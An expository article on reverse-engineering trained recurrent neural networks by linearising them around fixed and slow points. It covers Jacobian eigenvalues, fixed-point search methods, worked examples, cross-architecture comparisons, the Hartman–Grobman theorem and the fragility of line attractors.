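# Linear analysis of recurrent neural networks around fixed points, and its limits under chaos

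## What does it mean to linearise a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network with feedback connections, so its activity at one moment depends on its activity a moment earlier. Neuroscientists use such networks as models of brain circuits, and engineers have used them to process text and other sequences. Training adjusts the connection strengths until the network's outputs fit a task, but researchers still have to work out how the trained network computes those outputs.

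One way to analyse a recurrent network is to treat it as a dynamical system, meaning a set of quantities that change over time by a fixed rule, and to look for its fixed points, the states at which the rule produces no change. Near a fixed point, a nonlinear rule behaves almost like a linear one, and mathematicians can solve linear systems completely. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2013) turned this old idea into a practical method for trained networks. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) describes the fixed points as an interpretable "skeleton" of the full dynamics.

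### The network as a dynamical system

The state of a network is the vector of N numbers that it carries from one moment to the next. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define the term more generally, as the variables that fix a system's future once the present input is known, so that its earlier history no longer matters. The rule for changing the state comes in two notations:

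dx/dt = f(x, u) in continuous time

h(t+1) = F(h(t), u(t)) in discrete time

Here u is the input. The function f gives the velocity vector at every possible state, and F is the step map, which takes each state to the next one. The path the state follows from a given starting point is its trajectory.

The standard continuous-time network has one equation per unit:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σₖ Wᵢₖ tanh(xₖ) + Σₖ Bᵢₖ uₖ

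The first term is a leak, which on its own makes xᵢ decay towards zero by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time. The S-shaped function tanh converts each xₖ into an activity between −1 and 1. W is the connection matrix (J in much of the literature), whose entry Wᵢₖ is the strength of the connection from unit k to unit i, and B holds the input weights. Because tanh is bounded, the other units can contribute only a limited amount to xᵢ's rate of change, while the leak grows in proportion to xᵢ. All trajectories therefore stay bounded if the input is bounded, however strong the connections.

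A computer simulates this equation in short steps. If γ is the length of a step as a fraction of a unit's own time constant, the step map is

h(t+1) = (1 − γ) h(t) + γ [W tanh(h(t)) + B u(t)]

which is just h + γ f(h, u). Driscoll and colleagues set γ to 0.2 in a close variant of this network. Many networks in machine learning have only a step map, with no differential equation behind it.

The arrows showing how the network's state moves stay the same while the input u is constant, but a new value of u changes all of them. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on tasks in which the input changes only at the start of each phase, and analysed each phase as a separate dynamical system. In one task, the network receives a direction, holds it through a delay and then reports it. The phase before the direction arrives and the delay after it have identical inputs and therefore identical fixed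 points. The state ends up at different fixed points in the two phases because it enters them from different places.

### Fixed points and the Jacobian

A fixed point is a state x* that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant, so f(x*, u) = 0, or equivalently F(x*, u) = x*. Pollock (2020), in *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, introduces linearisation with the one-variable system dx/dt = sin x, whose velocity is zero at every multiple of π. At x = 0 the sine curve has slope 1, so a small deviation δ obeys dδ/dt ≈ δ and grows as eᵗ. At x = π the slope is −1, so a small deviation decays as e⁻ᵗ. The slopes therefore show which fixed points are stable without the equation's exact solution, which is an awkward formula.

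With N variables a matrix takes the place of the slope. Expanding the velocity around x* gives

f(x* + δ) = f(x*) + J δ + terms in δ² and higher

where J, the Jacobian, is the N by N matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of fᵢ with respect to xⱼ. At a fixed point the first term on the right vanishes. For small deviations the squares are negligible too, and what remains is the linear system dδ/dt ≈ J δ. To linearise a network is to make this replacement.

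For the standard network the Jacobian is short:

J = −I + W D

Here I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix holding each unit's slope, 1 − tanh²(xⱼ). A unit near the middle of its range has a slope close to 1 and passes on small changes at nearly full strength. A saturated unit, with activity near 1 or −1, has a slope near 0 and passes on almost none of a small change. The Jacobian therefore varies with the state even though W is fixed, so the same network can behave differently in different regions of state space. In discrete time, the Jacobian of the step map is I + γJ.

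Some papers, such as *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, write the equations for the units' activities instead of their summed inputs. Linearising them gives the matrix −I + D W, in which the slopes multiply the rows of W instead of its columns. W D and D W have the same eigenvalues, so the choice of form doesn't affect stability or time constants.

### From eigenvalues to time constants and frequencies

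An eigenvector of J is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, so J v = λ v, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. In continuous time, a deviation along v therefore stays along v and changes by the factor e^(λt). An eigenvector and its eigenvalue together are called a mode. When J has a full set of N eigenvectors, as nearly every matrix does, any small deviation is a sum of modes that evolve independently. In discrete time, each step multiplies a deviation along v by the eigenvalue, here written μ.

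| | Continuous time, eigenvalue λ | Discrete time, eigenvalue μ |
|---|---|---|
| Factor after time t | e^(λt) | μᵗ |
| The mode decays if | the real part of λ is below 0 | the modulus of μ is below 1 |
| The mode grows if | the real part of λ is above 0 | the modulus of μ is above 1 |
| Time constant | 1 / absolute value of the real part | 1 / absolute value of ln(modulus) |
| Oscillation frequency | imaginary part / 2π | angle of μ / 2π, in cycles per step |

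If every mode decays, the fixed point is an attractor, and nearby states converge to it. If every mode grows, it is a repeller. A saddle has both decaying and growing modes, so states approach it along some directions and leave along others.

The time constant is the time over which a mode shrinks or grows by a factor of e. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams et al., 2019) derives the discrete-time formula by setting μᵗ equal to e^(−t/τ) and solving for τ. A modulus of 0.5 gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.9 gives 9.5, and 0.99 gives about 100, so small differences near 1 have a large effect on how long a trace of an input lasts. In continuous time, the same is true of eigenvalues near 0. The leak alone contributes −1 to every eigenvalue. If the connections add 0.99 along some direction, the eigenvalue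 there is −0.01, and the network holds a value along it a hundred times longer than a single unit could. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) notes that a network can add up inputs along such slow directions and maintain the result. A curve of fixed or slow points that attracts nearby states is a line attractor, and position along it can store a continuous quantity.

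Eigenvalues can also be complex. For a real matrix, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and each pair describes a rotation in which the deviation spirals inwards or outwards in a plane. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, tested the frequencies that such pairs predict. They trained networks of 100 units, at 1,000 steps per second, to switch between rhythms in four frequency bands. In one network they located a fixed point near the average activity of each of the two fastest rhythms. Each fixed point had exactly one complex pair with modulus above 1, and the angles of the two pairs correspond to 27.7 and 34.4 Hz. When the network ran freely from those average activities, it oscillated at 26.6 and 32.0 Hz. The linear predictions are about 4 and 7.5 per cent too high, which is close, given that the real oscillation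 is a loop of finite size and the eigenvalue strictly applies only at the fixed point. However, the comparison covers only one network, which they picked because largely the same units carried both rhythms.

The moduli in that network were 1.008 and 1.011, so in the linear approximation the oscillation grows e-fold every 126 or 91 milliseconds, without limit. The eigenvalues give the oscillation's frequency and early growth rate, but not its final amplitude. An unstable complex pair does not guarantee a lasting oscillation either. *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a modulus above 1 proves the fixed point unstable but does not imply a periodic orbit. In its networks, sustained oscillations did appear once the largest modulus crossed 1 during training, but establishing this required simulation.

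The eigenvalues have to be computed from the update that the network actually runs, because a coarse time step can change whether a mode decays or grows. A continuous-time eigenvalue λ becomes μ = 1 + γλ in a network simulated with step size γ. With λ = −0.1 + 2i, the mode decays slowly in continuous time, but at γ = 0.2 the modulus of μ is 1.06, so the mode grows in the simulation.

### Slow points

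Linearisation can also work around a slow point, a state that changes only slightly over the time a task takes. The expansion then keeps the constant term f(x*), which acts as a small steady drift. For the linear approximation to be useful, Sussillo and Barak require J δ to be larger than both this drift and the quadratic term. A fixed point has no drift, so any small enough deviation meets this condition, except along directions in which J vanishes. Around a slow point, the deviation must also be large enough for J δ to exceed the drift, so the usable region is roughly a ring.

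Their example is the system dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a), dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂. It has two fixed points when a is negative, which merge at a = 0 and disappear when a is positive. When a is just above zero, trajectories still converge on the region where the fixed points merged and slow down as they pass through it. At the slowest point, x₁ = 1/2 and x₂ = 1/2 + a/2, the Jacobian has eigenvalues 0 and −2 (the −√2 printed in the paper is an error). Nearby states quickly approach a line, then move slowly along it at a speed proportional to a. A search for exact fixed points would find none, so it would miss the slow region that organises the motion.

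### A worked example

Sussillo and Barak also give a two-variable system small enough to analyse by hand:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²) x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The second velocity is zero only when x₂ = x₁/2, and the first only when x₂ = 0 or x₁ = ±1. The fixed points, where both are zero, are therefore (0, 0), (1, 1/2) and (−1, −1/2). The Jacobian has first row (−2x₁x₂, 1 − x₁²) and second row (1/2, −1).

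At the origin, the Jacobian has rows (0, 1) and (1/2, −1). Its eigenvalues, the roots of λ² + λ − 1/2 = 0, are 0.366 and −1.366, so the origin is a saddle. The growing mode points along (1, 0.366) with a time constant of 2.7, and the decaying mode points along (1, −1.366) with a time constant of 0.73. At each of the other two fixed points, the rows are (−1, 0) and (1/2, −1) and both eigenvalues are −1, so these points are attractors. In this rare case, the matrix has only one independent eigenvector, which adds a term proportional to t e⁻ᵗ to the decay but does not prevent it.

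A small displacement from the saddle to (0.1, 0) combines 0.079 of the growing mode with 0.021 of the decaying one, so the linear system gives x₁ ≈ 0.079 e^(0.366t) + 0.021 e^(−1.366t). The decaying part has almost vanished after three time units, and the growing part moves the state along (1, 0.366), towards the attractor at (1, 1/2). Near the origin, the saddle's decaying direction marks the border between displacements that lead to this attractor and those that lead to the other.

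How long does the linear account hold? Start the state on the growing mode itself, at (0.01, 0.00366), and compare x₁ in the linear system with x₁ from a numerical solution of the full equations:

| Time | x₁, linear system | x₁, full system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 15 | 1.00 |

The linear system gets the direction and initial rate right, and even at time 10, after the deviation has grown more than thirtyfold, its error is about 6 per cent. Later, the factor 1 − x₁² shrinks to zero as x₁ approaches 1, so the full system stops at the attractor, while the linear system, which lacks this factor, grows without limit. We cannot infer from the Jacobian at the origin that there is an attractor at (1, 1/2).

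The same happens in networks. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports trained networks whose linearisation predicts exponential divergence but whose activity stays bounded. The paper attributes this to training, since a network whose activity diverged could not do its task. That seems to give training too much credit, because the saturation of tanh bounds activity just as tightly in an untrained network. Training can, however, influence where the state goes once the growth stops.

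In the two-variable system, the linear approximations at the three fixed points together explain nearly all of the behaviour. Every trajectory that starts with x₁ between −1 and 1 ends at one of the attractors, except those that start exactly on the border, which converge to the saddle. A trained network may have hundreds of variables, and its fixed points have to be found by numerical search. Pollock warns that such a search can easily find fixed points that are far from any state the network visits during its task and have no bearing on how the network performs it.

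A recurrent network may also never settle, because its dynamics can be chaotic. Chaos is bounded motion that never settles or repeats, and in which nearby states separate exponentially on average. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) studies chaos in the standard network with strong random connections, using the largest Lyapunov exponent to measure the average rate of separation. A chaotic network still has a Jacobian at every state and can still have fixed points, each with a linear approximation that is accurate nearby. This leaves open when a set of such local approximations explains what a network does.

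## How are fixed points found in a trained network, and what do they reveal?

Algebra is enough to find the fixed points of the two-variable example, but finding those of a 1,000-unit network means solving 1,000 coupled nonlinear equations, which researchers do numerically.

The simplest search is to run the network and wait until the state stops moving, which finds attractors. Running the equations backwards in time swaps growth and decay, so the state converges to repellers. Sussillo and Barak point out that neither direction leads to a saddle. A saddle has at least one growing mode, and any deviation along it eventually carries the state away. In the two-variable worked example, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ along the growing mode reaches 0.1 after about 94 time units. Backwards in time, that mode decays, but the modes that used to decay grow and carry the state away.

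A network can also relax for too long. In *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020), the researchers let navigation networks relax towards their attractors and measured how well a decoder could still read the agent's position from the state. Accuracy began to fall after about 25 steps, which they interpreted as a sign that further relaxation led to irrelevant fixed points.

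### Minimising the speed

Sussillo and Barak turned the search into a minimisation problem. They defined

q(x) = ½ |f(x, u)|²

which is half the squared speed of the state, the same formula as the kinetic energy of an object of unit mass. It is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, so a computer can start from some state, move it downhill on q, and see where it stops.

Saddles are no harder to find by minimising q than attractors. The gradient of q is Jᵀf, where Jᵀ is the transpose of the Jacobian. At a fixed point, the matrix of second derivatives of q reduces to JᵀJ, which never has a negative eigenvalue. For the saddle in the worked example, JᵀJ has rows (0.25, −0.5) and (−0.5, 2), with eigenvalues 0.12 and 2.13, so q curves upwards in every direction around the saddle, even though the dynamics push the state away along one of them.

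The minimiser can also stop at a point where the network's state is still changing. The gradient Jᵀf is zero there because Jᵀ maps the nonzero velocity f to zero, which requires the Jacobian J to have a zero eigenvalue. Sussillo and Barak call such a local minimum a ghost of a fixed point. One example is the slow point that remains after two fixed points merge and disappear. The same search can therefore find both fixed points and slow points.

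The full procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task and draw a random sample of the states it visits.
2. Choose a constant input.
3. Minimise q from each sampled state. Sussillo and Barak used a standard Matlab optimiser and gave it the gradient, with JᵀJ as an approximation to the second derivatives.
4. Sort the end states by their value of q. If it is about as small as the optimiser's tolerance, the state is a fixed point. If the optimiser stops at a larger value, the state is a ghost. To collect slow points, stop each run as soon as q falls below a chosen cutoff.
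5. Merge end states that are the same point up to numerical error.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point, and read off how many modes grow, how fast the others decay and whether any of them rotate.
7. Start the network just off each unstable point, along its growing modes, and record where it goes.

Sampling real trajectories in the first step keeps the search near states that the network uses. The search needs many starting points because q has many minima and each run finds only one. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) reports a search from 10,000 states. For each rhythm, Yamaguti and Nakamura started from the average activity and five slightly perturbed copies of it. These six starting points are enough to locate a fixed point near the average, but they reveal almost nothing about the rest of state space.

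The cutoff in step 4 is a matter of judgement. The state moves at speed √(2q), so at q = 10⁻⁴ it moves 0.014 per unit of time and would drift 0.4 over a task lasting 30 time units. At q = 10⁻¹⁰ it would drift only 0.0004. The value of q also depends on whether the network is written in continuous or discrete time. In discrete time, q is usually defined as ½ |F(h, u) − h|², which measures movement per step. For a network simulated with step size γ, this is γ² times the continuous-time value, so at γ = 0.2 the same state's q is 25 times smaller. Cutoffs from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

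### Why the input stays constant during the search

The velocity at every state depends on the input, so the fixed points move as the input changes. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) tracks this motion in a recurrent network that classifies images, in which a memory feeding the recurrence changes at every step. The state trailed the fixed point by one step, and the gap between them matched the point's latest movement almost exactly in length (median ratio 1.01) and direction (median cosine 0.995). A plot of the network's states alone would therefore not show where the current fixed point was.

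Researchers must choose a constant input value based on the task. When inputs were brief pulses and the behaviour of interest happened between them, Sussillo and Barak set the input to zero. When a steady input specified what the network should do, they kept it at its actual value, since the fixed points would not exist without it. They left periods of changing input to future work.

### A three-bit memory

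Their first network had 1,000 units, three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally sends a pulse of +1 or −1. Each output has to show the sign of the latest pulse on its matching input and ignore the other two inputs. The network must therefore be able to hold eight memories, one for each combination of three signs. Training changed only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the network, so training also changed its dynamics.

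Sussillo and Barak drove the network through all the transitions between memories, sampled 600 states from these trajectories and minimised q starting from each one. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each memory, and two had four growing modes each. That leaves 16 saddles with one growing mode each.

For comparison, three separate one-bit memories, each with two attractors and a saddle between them, would together have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 fixed points, because any combination of their individual fixed points is a fixed point of the combined system. These would be arranged like the corners, edge midpoints, face centres and centre of a cube.

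| Growing modes | Three separate one-bit memories | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 26 |

As in the two-variable example, each saddle with one growing mode lies on the boundary between two attractors, here two memories, and a pulse flips a bit if it pushes the state across that boundary. Only 12 pairs of memories differ by a single bit, so with 16 saddles some pairs have more than one. Sussillo and Barak say that these redundant saddles do not appear in networks that people design to store eight patterns. They found no obvious use for the two points with four growing modes, whose unstable directions seem to connect three memories each.

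The researchers tested the saddles' role in the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) by raising the pulse's amplitude from 0 to 1 in small increments. As the pulse grew stronger, the trajectories passed closer to the saddle, but the state still returned to the old memory. Beyond a certain amplitude, it crossed over and settled in the new one. This is better evidence than the map of fixed points alone, because the researchers intervened on the network and it switched where the map implied it would. They tested only one of the 24 single-bit transitions.

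### A sine-wave generator

The second network is a harder case for the method because its state never comes near a fixed point while it performs its task. It had 200 units and received a constant input that specified one of 51 frequencies, evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time. Its task was to output a sine wave with that frequency and an amplitude of 1.

The search held the input at each of its 51 values in turn and found a fixed point in the middle of every orbit. The four slowest oscillations had a second fixed point outside the orbit, which Sussillo and Barak set aside because the faster oscillations worked without one. Each central point had 198 decaying modes and one complex pair that grew. The decaying modes pull the state onto a plane, and the growing pair makes it spiral outwards in that plane.

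The rotation rate given by the imaginary part of the growing pair agreed closely with the target frequency in all 51 cases. Surprisingly, the approximation around the centre held even this far out. Sussillo and Barak looked for the reason and found that the linear term of the expansion was at least twice as large as the quadratic term along all 51 orbits. As in the rhythm-switching network, however, the eigenvalues do not give the amplitude.

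### A moving average stored on a plane

The third network had 100 units and received one-second pulses with random values between −1 and 1, at intervals of 5 to 30 seconds. After each pulse, it had to output the average of the last two pulse values. This required it to store two continuous values and, on each new pulse, replace the older value with the more recent one and store the new value.

The trained network had a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. This approximates the plane of attracting fixed points that a designer would probably build, with one direction for each value. At every slow point, two modes had eigenvalues near zero and the other 98 decayed quickly, so the state soon fell onto the sheet and then hardly moved. Only two points came close to being exact fixed points, with q around 10⁻²¹, and Sussillo and Barak concede that even these might be ghosts. When they ran the network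 for 1,000 seconds without input, the state drifted along the sheet in a pattern organised by those two points. The drift is too slow to matter in a typical 30-second run.

*Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* gives a general reason to expect this. A fixed point holds a state forever, but training covers only a finite time, so it doesn't reward a network for holding a state longer than the task requires.

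Sussillo and Barak then tried to replace the network with linear systems. They collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰, a compromise between accurate linear approximations and full coverage of the sheet. At each time step, they found the slow point closest to the current state and updated the state using the linear system at that point. They ran the linear systems and the real network for 20 seconds from the same states and compared the two stored values. The mean squared error was 0.0067 for the newly stored pulse and 0.074 for the value that had to shift into the older position.

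The pulse values were distributed evenly between −1 and 1, which gives a variance of 1/3, so those errors are about 2 and 22 per cent of the variance. The patchwork therefore reproduced the storage of a new value well and the shift of the old one only roughly. The test was also easier because the full network ran through the one-second pulse and the comparison began only when the pulse had ended. The result supports a linear account of how the state settles on the sheet, but doesn't test how a strong input pushes it off.

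To check whether the picture depends on finely tuned connections, they also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to the recurrent connections. The output then drifted noticeably, though its mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average. The search still found the sheet in roughly the same place, but q was higher all over it and one fixed point was detached from it.

### Do networks trained on the same task share their fixed points?

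Each of these findings comes from a single trained network, and another network could solve the same task with a different arrangement of fixed points. To find out, researchers had to search many networks of different types, which software made practical. In 2018 Golub and Sussillo released FixedPointFinder, a toolbox for networks written in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. TensorFlow computes derivatives automatically, so users don't have to work out the Jacobian by hand for each new type of network. The Python package canns contains a similar finder, which by default runs for up to 5,000 iterations with a tolerance of 10⁻¹² on q.

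In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks varied in size, activation function, strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), random starting weights and architecture. Of the four architectures, one was a plain recurrent network and three were gated, meaning they have extra units that control how much of the old state is kept at each update.

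Two of the tasks were versions of the three-bit memory and the sine-wave generator. For the memory task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the networks in two ways. To compare the shape of the activity, they fed two networks the same inputs and measured how well a linear transformation could align their states. They also started each network 100 times from just beside each of its fixed points and recorded which fixed point it reached. The resulting table of transition probabilities leaves out distances, angles and the paths between fixed points.

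The shape of the activity depended strongly on architecture and activation function. On the third task, an untrained network could resemble a trained one more closely than two trained networks with different activation functions resembled each other. But the transition tables for the three-bit memory were very similar across all the architectures. A representative network had eight attractors, with saddles between them that had one, two or three growing modes, the same kinds of fixed point as in the cube.

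On the sine task, every type of network that trained successfully had one fixed point per target frequency. The linearization at each point had a slightly unstable pair of complex eigenvalues whose frequency was close to the target. The small frequency errors differed systematically between architectures, so the contribution of the nonlinear terms depends on the architecture.

In the third task, a network receives two noisy signals and a context signal that determines which one to add up and which to ignore. All the architectures solved it with an approximate line attractor, but the number of modes supporting the attractor depended on the architecture. The plain network added up its input along a single mode with an eigenvalue of 1, whereas the gated networks spread the computation over many modes with eigenvalues near 1. The arrangement of points along the line also varied with the activation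 function.

Two choices in the study limit how widely its result applies. Comparing transition tables requires equal numbers of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks whose count differed from the most common one. These were fewer than 10 per cent of the networks, but they were the most likely to have a different arrangement. The study also trained every network with stochastic gradient descent. Sussillo and Barak's three-bit network, trained with a different method, had the same eight attractors but a different set of unstable points, so the task seems to constrain which memories exist more tightly than it constrains the points between them.

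Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026, *JEDI*) fitted new networks to the activity of a network trained to remember a direction, without giving the fitting procedure the original connections. The fitted networks still had a similar arrangement of fixed points, with a central one at first and an approximate ring of points, one for each target, later in the task. Activity on a task can therefore be enough to recover the fixed points behind it, at least when the activity comes from a network of known type.

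When networks share a mechanism, researchers can compare its numerical details. In *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network*, Abulikemu, Radmard and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network for each participant in a brain-imaging study of schizophrenia, using that person's scan to constrain the connections. All the networks learned working-memory tasks. Those based on brains with a wider functional separation between sensory and association areas settled into more stable states during the memory delay, with lower energy and smaller maximal Jacobian eigenvalues.

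### Can a search miss fixed points?

Each minimisation ends at one point, so the search finds only the points that its runs reach. Using more starting states, or finding nothing new in a second round, makes it less likely that many points were missed but cannot rule it out.

The three-bit memory shows that such gaps do occur. The published equations for that network have no constant terms, and the search set the input to zero. Because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), reversing every sign in a fixed point then gives another fixed point. The origin is always a fixed point of these equations, and it is the only state that this reversal leaves unchanged. The other fixed points therefore come in pairs, so a complete list, if finite, must contain an odd number of points. Sussillo and Barak's list has 26, so at least one is missing.

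The Poincaré–Hopf theorem gives a stronger check. It applies to this network because the leak pulls all distant states inwards. As long as no fixed point has a zero eigenvalue, the points with an even number of growing modes must outnumber those with an odd number by exactly one. The 27 points of the cube pass, with 14 even and 13 odd. Of the 26 points found in the trained network, 10 are even and 16 are odd, so at least seven even points are missing from the list. This doesn't undermine the explanation of how a pulse flips a bit, which rests on a saddle that the researchers found and tested. A list can also pass the check and still be incomplete, because missing even and odd points can cancel out.

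Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, instead search along curves that contain the fixed points. They choose a direction c and consider all the states whose velocity is parallel to it, so that f(x) = αc for some number α. The solutions of these N equations in N + 1 unknowns normally form curves, which they call a directional fiber. Every fixed point lies on the fiber for any c, because α = 0 there. A computer can follow the curve in small steps, correct each step with Newton's method (which solves equations by repeated linear approximation), and collect the points where α is zero. For networks with an invertible connection matrix, Katz and Reggia derived a step size that guarantees the computer stays on the curve and does not jump to another part of it.

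The traversal reaches many fixed points from one start, but it can miss others, since a fiber may consist of several separate curves and the computer follows only the one it started on. On one network of 64 units, the traversal found 694 fixed points that an existing solver missed, and the solver found 476 that the traversal missed. Katz and Reggia checked whether rounding errors could explain the difference, but even if they had wrongly rejected every doubtful point from the solver, that would add only 86. Neither method came close to a full list, and combining their results does not guarantee one. Katz and Reggia say they know of no efficient method that locates all the fixed points of an arbitrary network. *Fixed point geometry in chaotic neural networks* (Stubenrauch, Keup and Kurth, 2025) still describes even the location of fixed points in high-dimensional systems as unknown.

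All the fixed points can be found in some networks. If each unit's activation function consists of straight segments, state space divides into regions in which the network is exactly linear. One can solve a linear system for each region, and the solution is a fixed point if it lies inside that region. The number of regions is usually enormous, but *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves a bound on how many need checking when the connection matrix has low rank, meaning that the units influence one another through only a few combined signals. In one such network, the exact method found all 17 fixed points, while an approximate search using the same amount of computation usually missed some. Checking every region may still take too much computation for networks of even moderate rank.

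## What does the mathematics guarantee near a fixed point, and where does the guarantee end?

Finding a fixed point is useful only if the linear system around it behaves like the network. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) gives the usual justification for assuming this, a theorem that David Grobman published in 1959 and Philip Hartman in 1960.

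### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

The theorem applies to hyperbolic fixed points, which have no neutral mode. In continuous time, this means no eigenvalue of the Jacobian J has real part 0, so every mode grows or decays exponentially. Near such a point, a continuous bending and stretching of state space can turn the network's trajectories into those of the linear system.

In symbols, let φₜ(x) be the state that the network reaches at time t from x. *A Note on Local Mode-in-State Participation Factors for Nonlinear Systems* (2018) gives the full statement. If f has continuous first derivatives and x* is hyperbolic, there is a neighbourhood U of x* and a continuous map H with a continuous inverse such that

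H(φₜ(x)) = e^(Jt) H(x)

for every x in U, as long as the trajectory stays in U. Running the network and then changing coordinates gives the same result as changing coordinates and then running the linear system.

For a step map F, the corresponding equation is H(F(x)) = A H(x), where A is the Jacobian of F at the fixed point. A must be invertible and have no eigenvalue of modulus 1. *Topological shadowing and the Grobman-Hartman Theorem* (Zgliczyński, 2014) proves this version by following each state both forwards and backwards, which works only if each state has a single predecessor. When the nonlinear terms give two states the same successor, Zgliczyński can still match the growing modes to those of the linear system, but H is no longer one-to-one. A continuous-time network always meets the invertibility condition, because one can run its equations backwards. A network that replaces its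 whole state at every step (γ = 1) has A = W D, which isn't invertible if W has low rank.

The theorem guarantees how the trajectories are arranged, including how many directions lead towards the fixed point and how many lead away, but not their timing. A continuous change of coordinates can turn one decay rate into another. For example, if x obeys dx/dt = −x, then y = x³ obeys dy/dt = −3y. Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, point out that every linear system whose modes all decay is equivalent in this sense to dy/dt = −y. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish an inward spiral from a direct approach, and it doesn't justify the time constants and frequencies that researchers read from eigenvalues.

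Preserving the eigenvalues requires a stronger result, because a change of coordinates is only guaranteed to preserve them if it and its inverse are differentiable. According to *On local linearization of control systems*, such a change can make a smooth system linear near a hyperbolic fixed point if the eigenvalues there have no resonance. A resonance occurs when one eigenvalue equals a sum of two or more eigenvalues, with repeats allowed, as in −2 = −1 − 1. The saddle in the two-variable worked example has no resonance, since the ratio of its eigenvalues, −(2 + √3), is irrational.

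The theorem also does not give the size of the neighbourhood. Zgliczyński's proof suggests what determines it. He writes the step map as a linear part plus a bounded nonlinear part, and requires the derivative of the nonlinear part to stay below a tolerance that depends on A and shrinks to zero as the modulus of any mode approaches 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest for slow modes, which networks use for memory.

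For an attractor, the neighbourhood can be the whole basin of attraction, the set of states that converge to it. *Global linearization and fiber bundle structure of invariant manifolds* (2017) credits this result to earlier work on fixed points that states approach exponentially. Kvalheim and Sontag removed the exponential condition with a construction that also shows how little such a result can reveal about the original dynamics. They surround the attractor with a closed surface that every trajectory crosses exactly once, then give each state a new position. The position's direction from the centre depends on where the state's trajectory crosses the surface. Its distance from the centre is e^τ, where τ is the time left until the crossing (negative afterwards). Since τ falls by 1 per unit of time, every trajectory in the new coordinates decays at rate 1, whatever the Jacobian was.

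### Neutral modes and line attractors

The systems dx/dt = −x³ and dx/dt = +x³ both have the Jacobian 0 at x = 0, so they have the same linearisation, which predicts no movement. Starting from x = 0.1, the first system takes 150 time units to halve its distance from zero, while the second reaches infinity after 50. When a fixed point has a neutral mode, the terms that linearisation discards determine whether it is stable.

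A single unit with a connection of strength w to itself, dx/dt = −x + w tanh(x), reaches this case at w = 1. At w = 0.99, its only fixed point is an attractor at zero. At w = 1.01, zero is a repeller and there are new attractors near 0.17 and −0.17.

Every line attractor made of exact fixed points has a neutral mode, because a state displaced along the line must stay where it is. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give an example with two units that inhibit each other:

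dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊

The brackets replace negative values with zero. Every state on the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a fixed point. Between the ends, both rows of the Jacobian are (−1, −1), so the eigenvalues are 0 along the segment and −2 perpendicular to it. The network can store a number between −1 and 1 as the difference x₁ − x₂.

If both inhibitory connections are multiplied by w, the eigenvalue along the segment is w − 1 while both units are active, so the stored number changes by a factor of e^((w−1)t) after time t.

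| w | Fixed points | Stored 0.5 after 10 time units | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | One attractor, in the middle | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1 | The whole segment | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.01 | An attractor at each end, a saddle in the middle | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Changing the weights by 1 per cent destroys the line of fixed points, although the network still stores the number fairly well over 10 time units. Ságodi and colleagues found the same fragility in rings of fixed points, which networks can use to store an angle. They added random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights of a six-unit model of how fruit flies track their heading, and the ring broke into 2 to 12 separate fixed points. Khona and Fiete (2021) also describe continuous attractors breaking into discrete ones when the symmetry of their weights is disrupted enough, in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*.

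A small change to a network with a curve of fixed points usually leaves an attracting curve nearby. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Neil Fenichel to show that this holds if the original curve is closed and bounded and states approach it at exponential rates. States on the new curve stay on it unless they leave at its ends, and they drift at a speed proportional to the change. Averaged over the curve, a stored value moves at most t times the maximum drift speed in time t. The paper also proves a converse, that some perturbation no larger than the drift speed turns a suitable slow curve back into a true continuous attractor.

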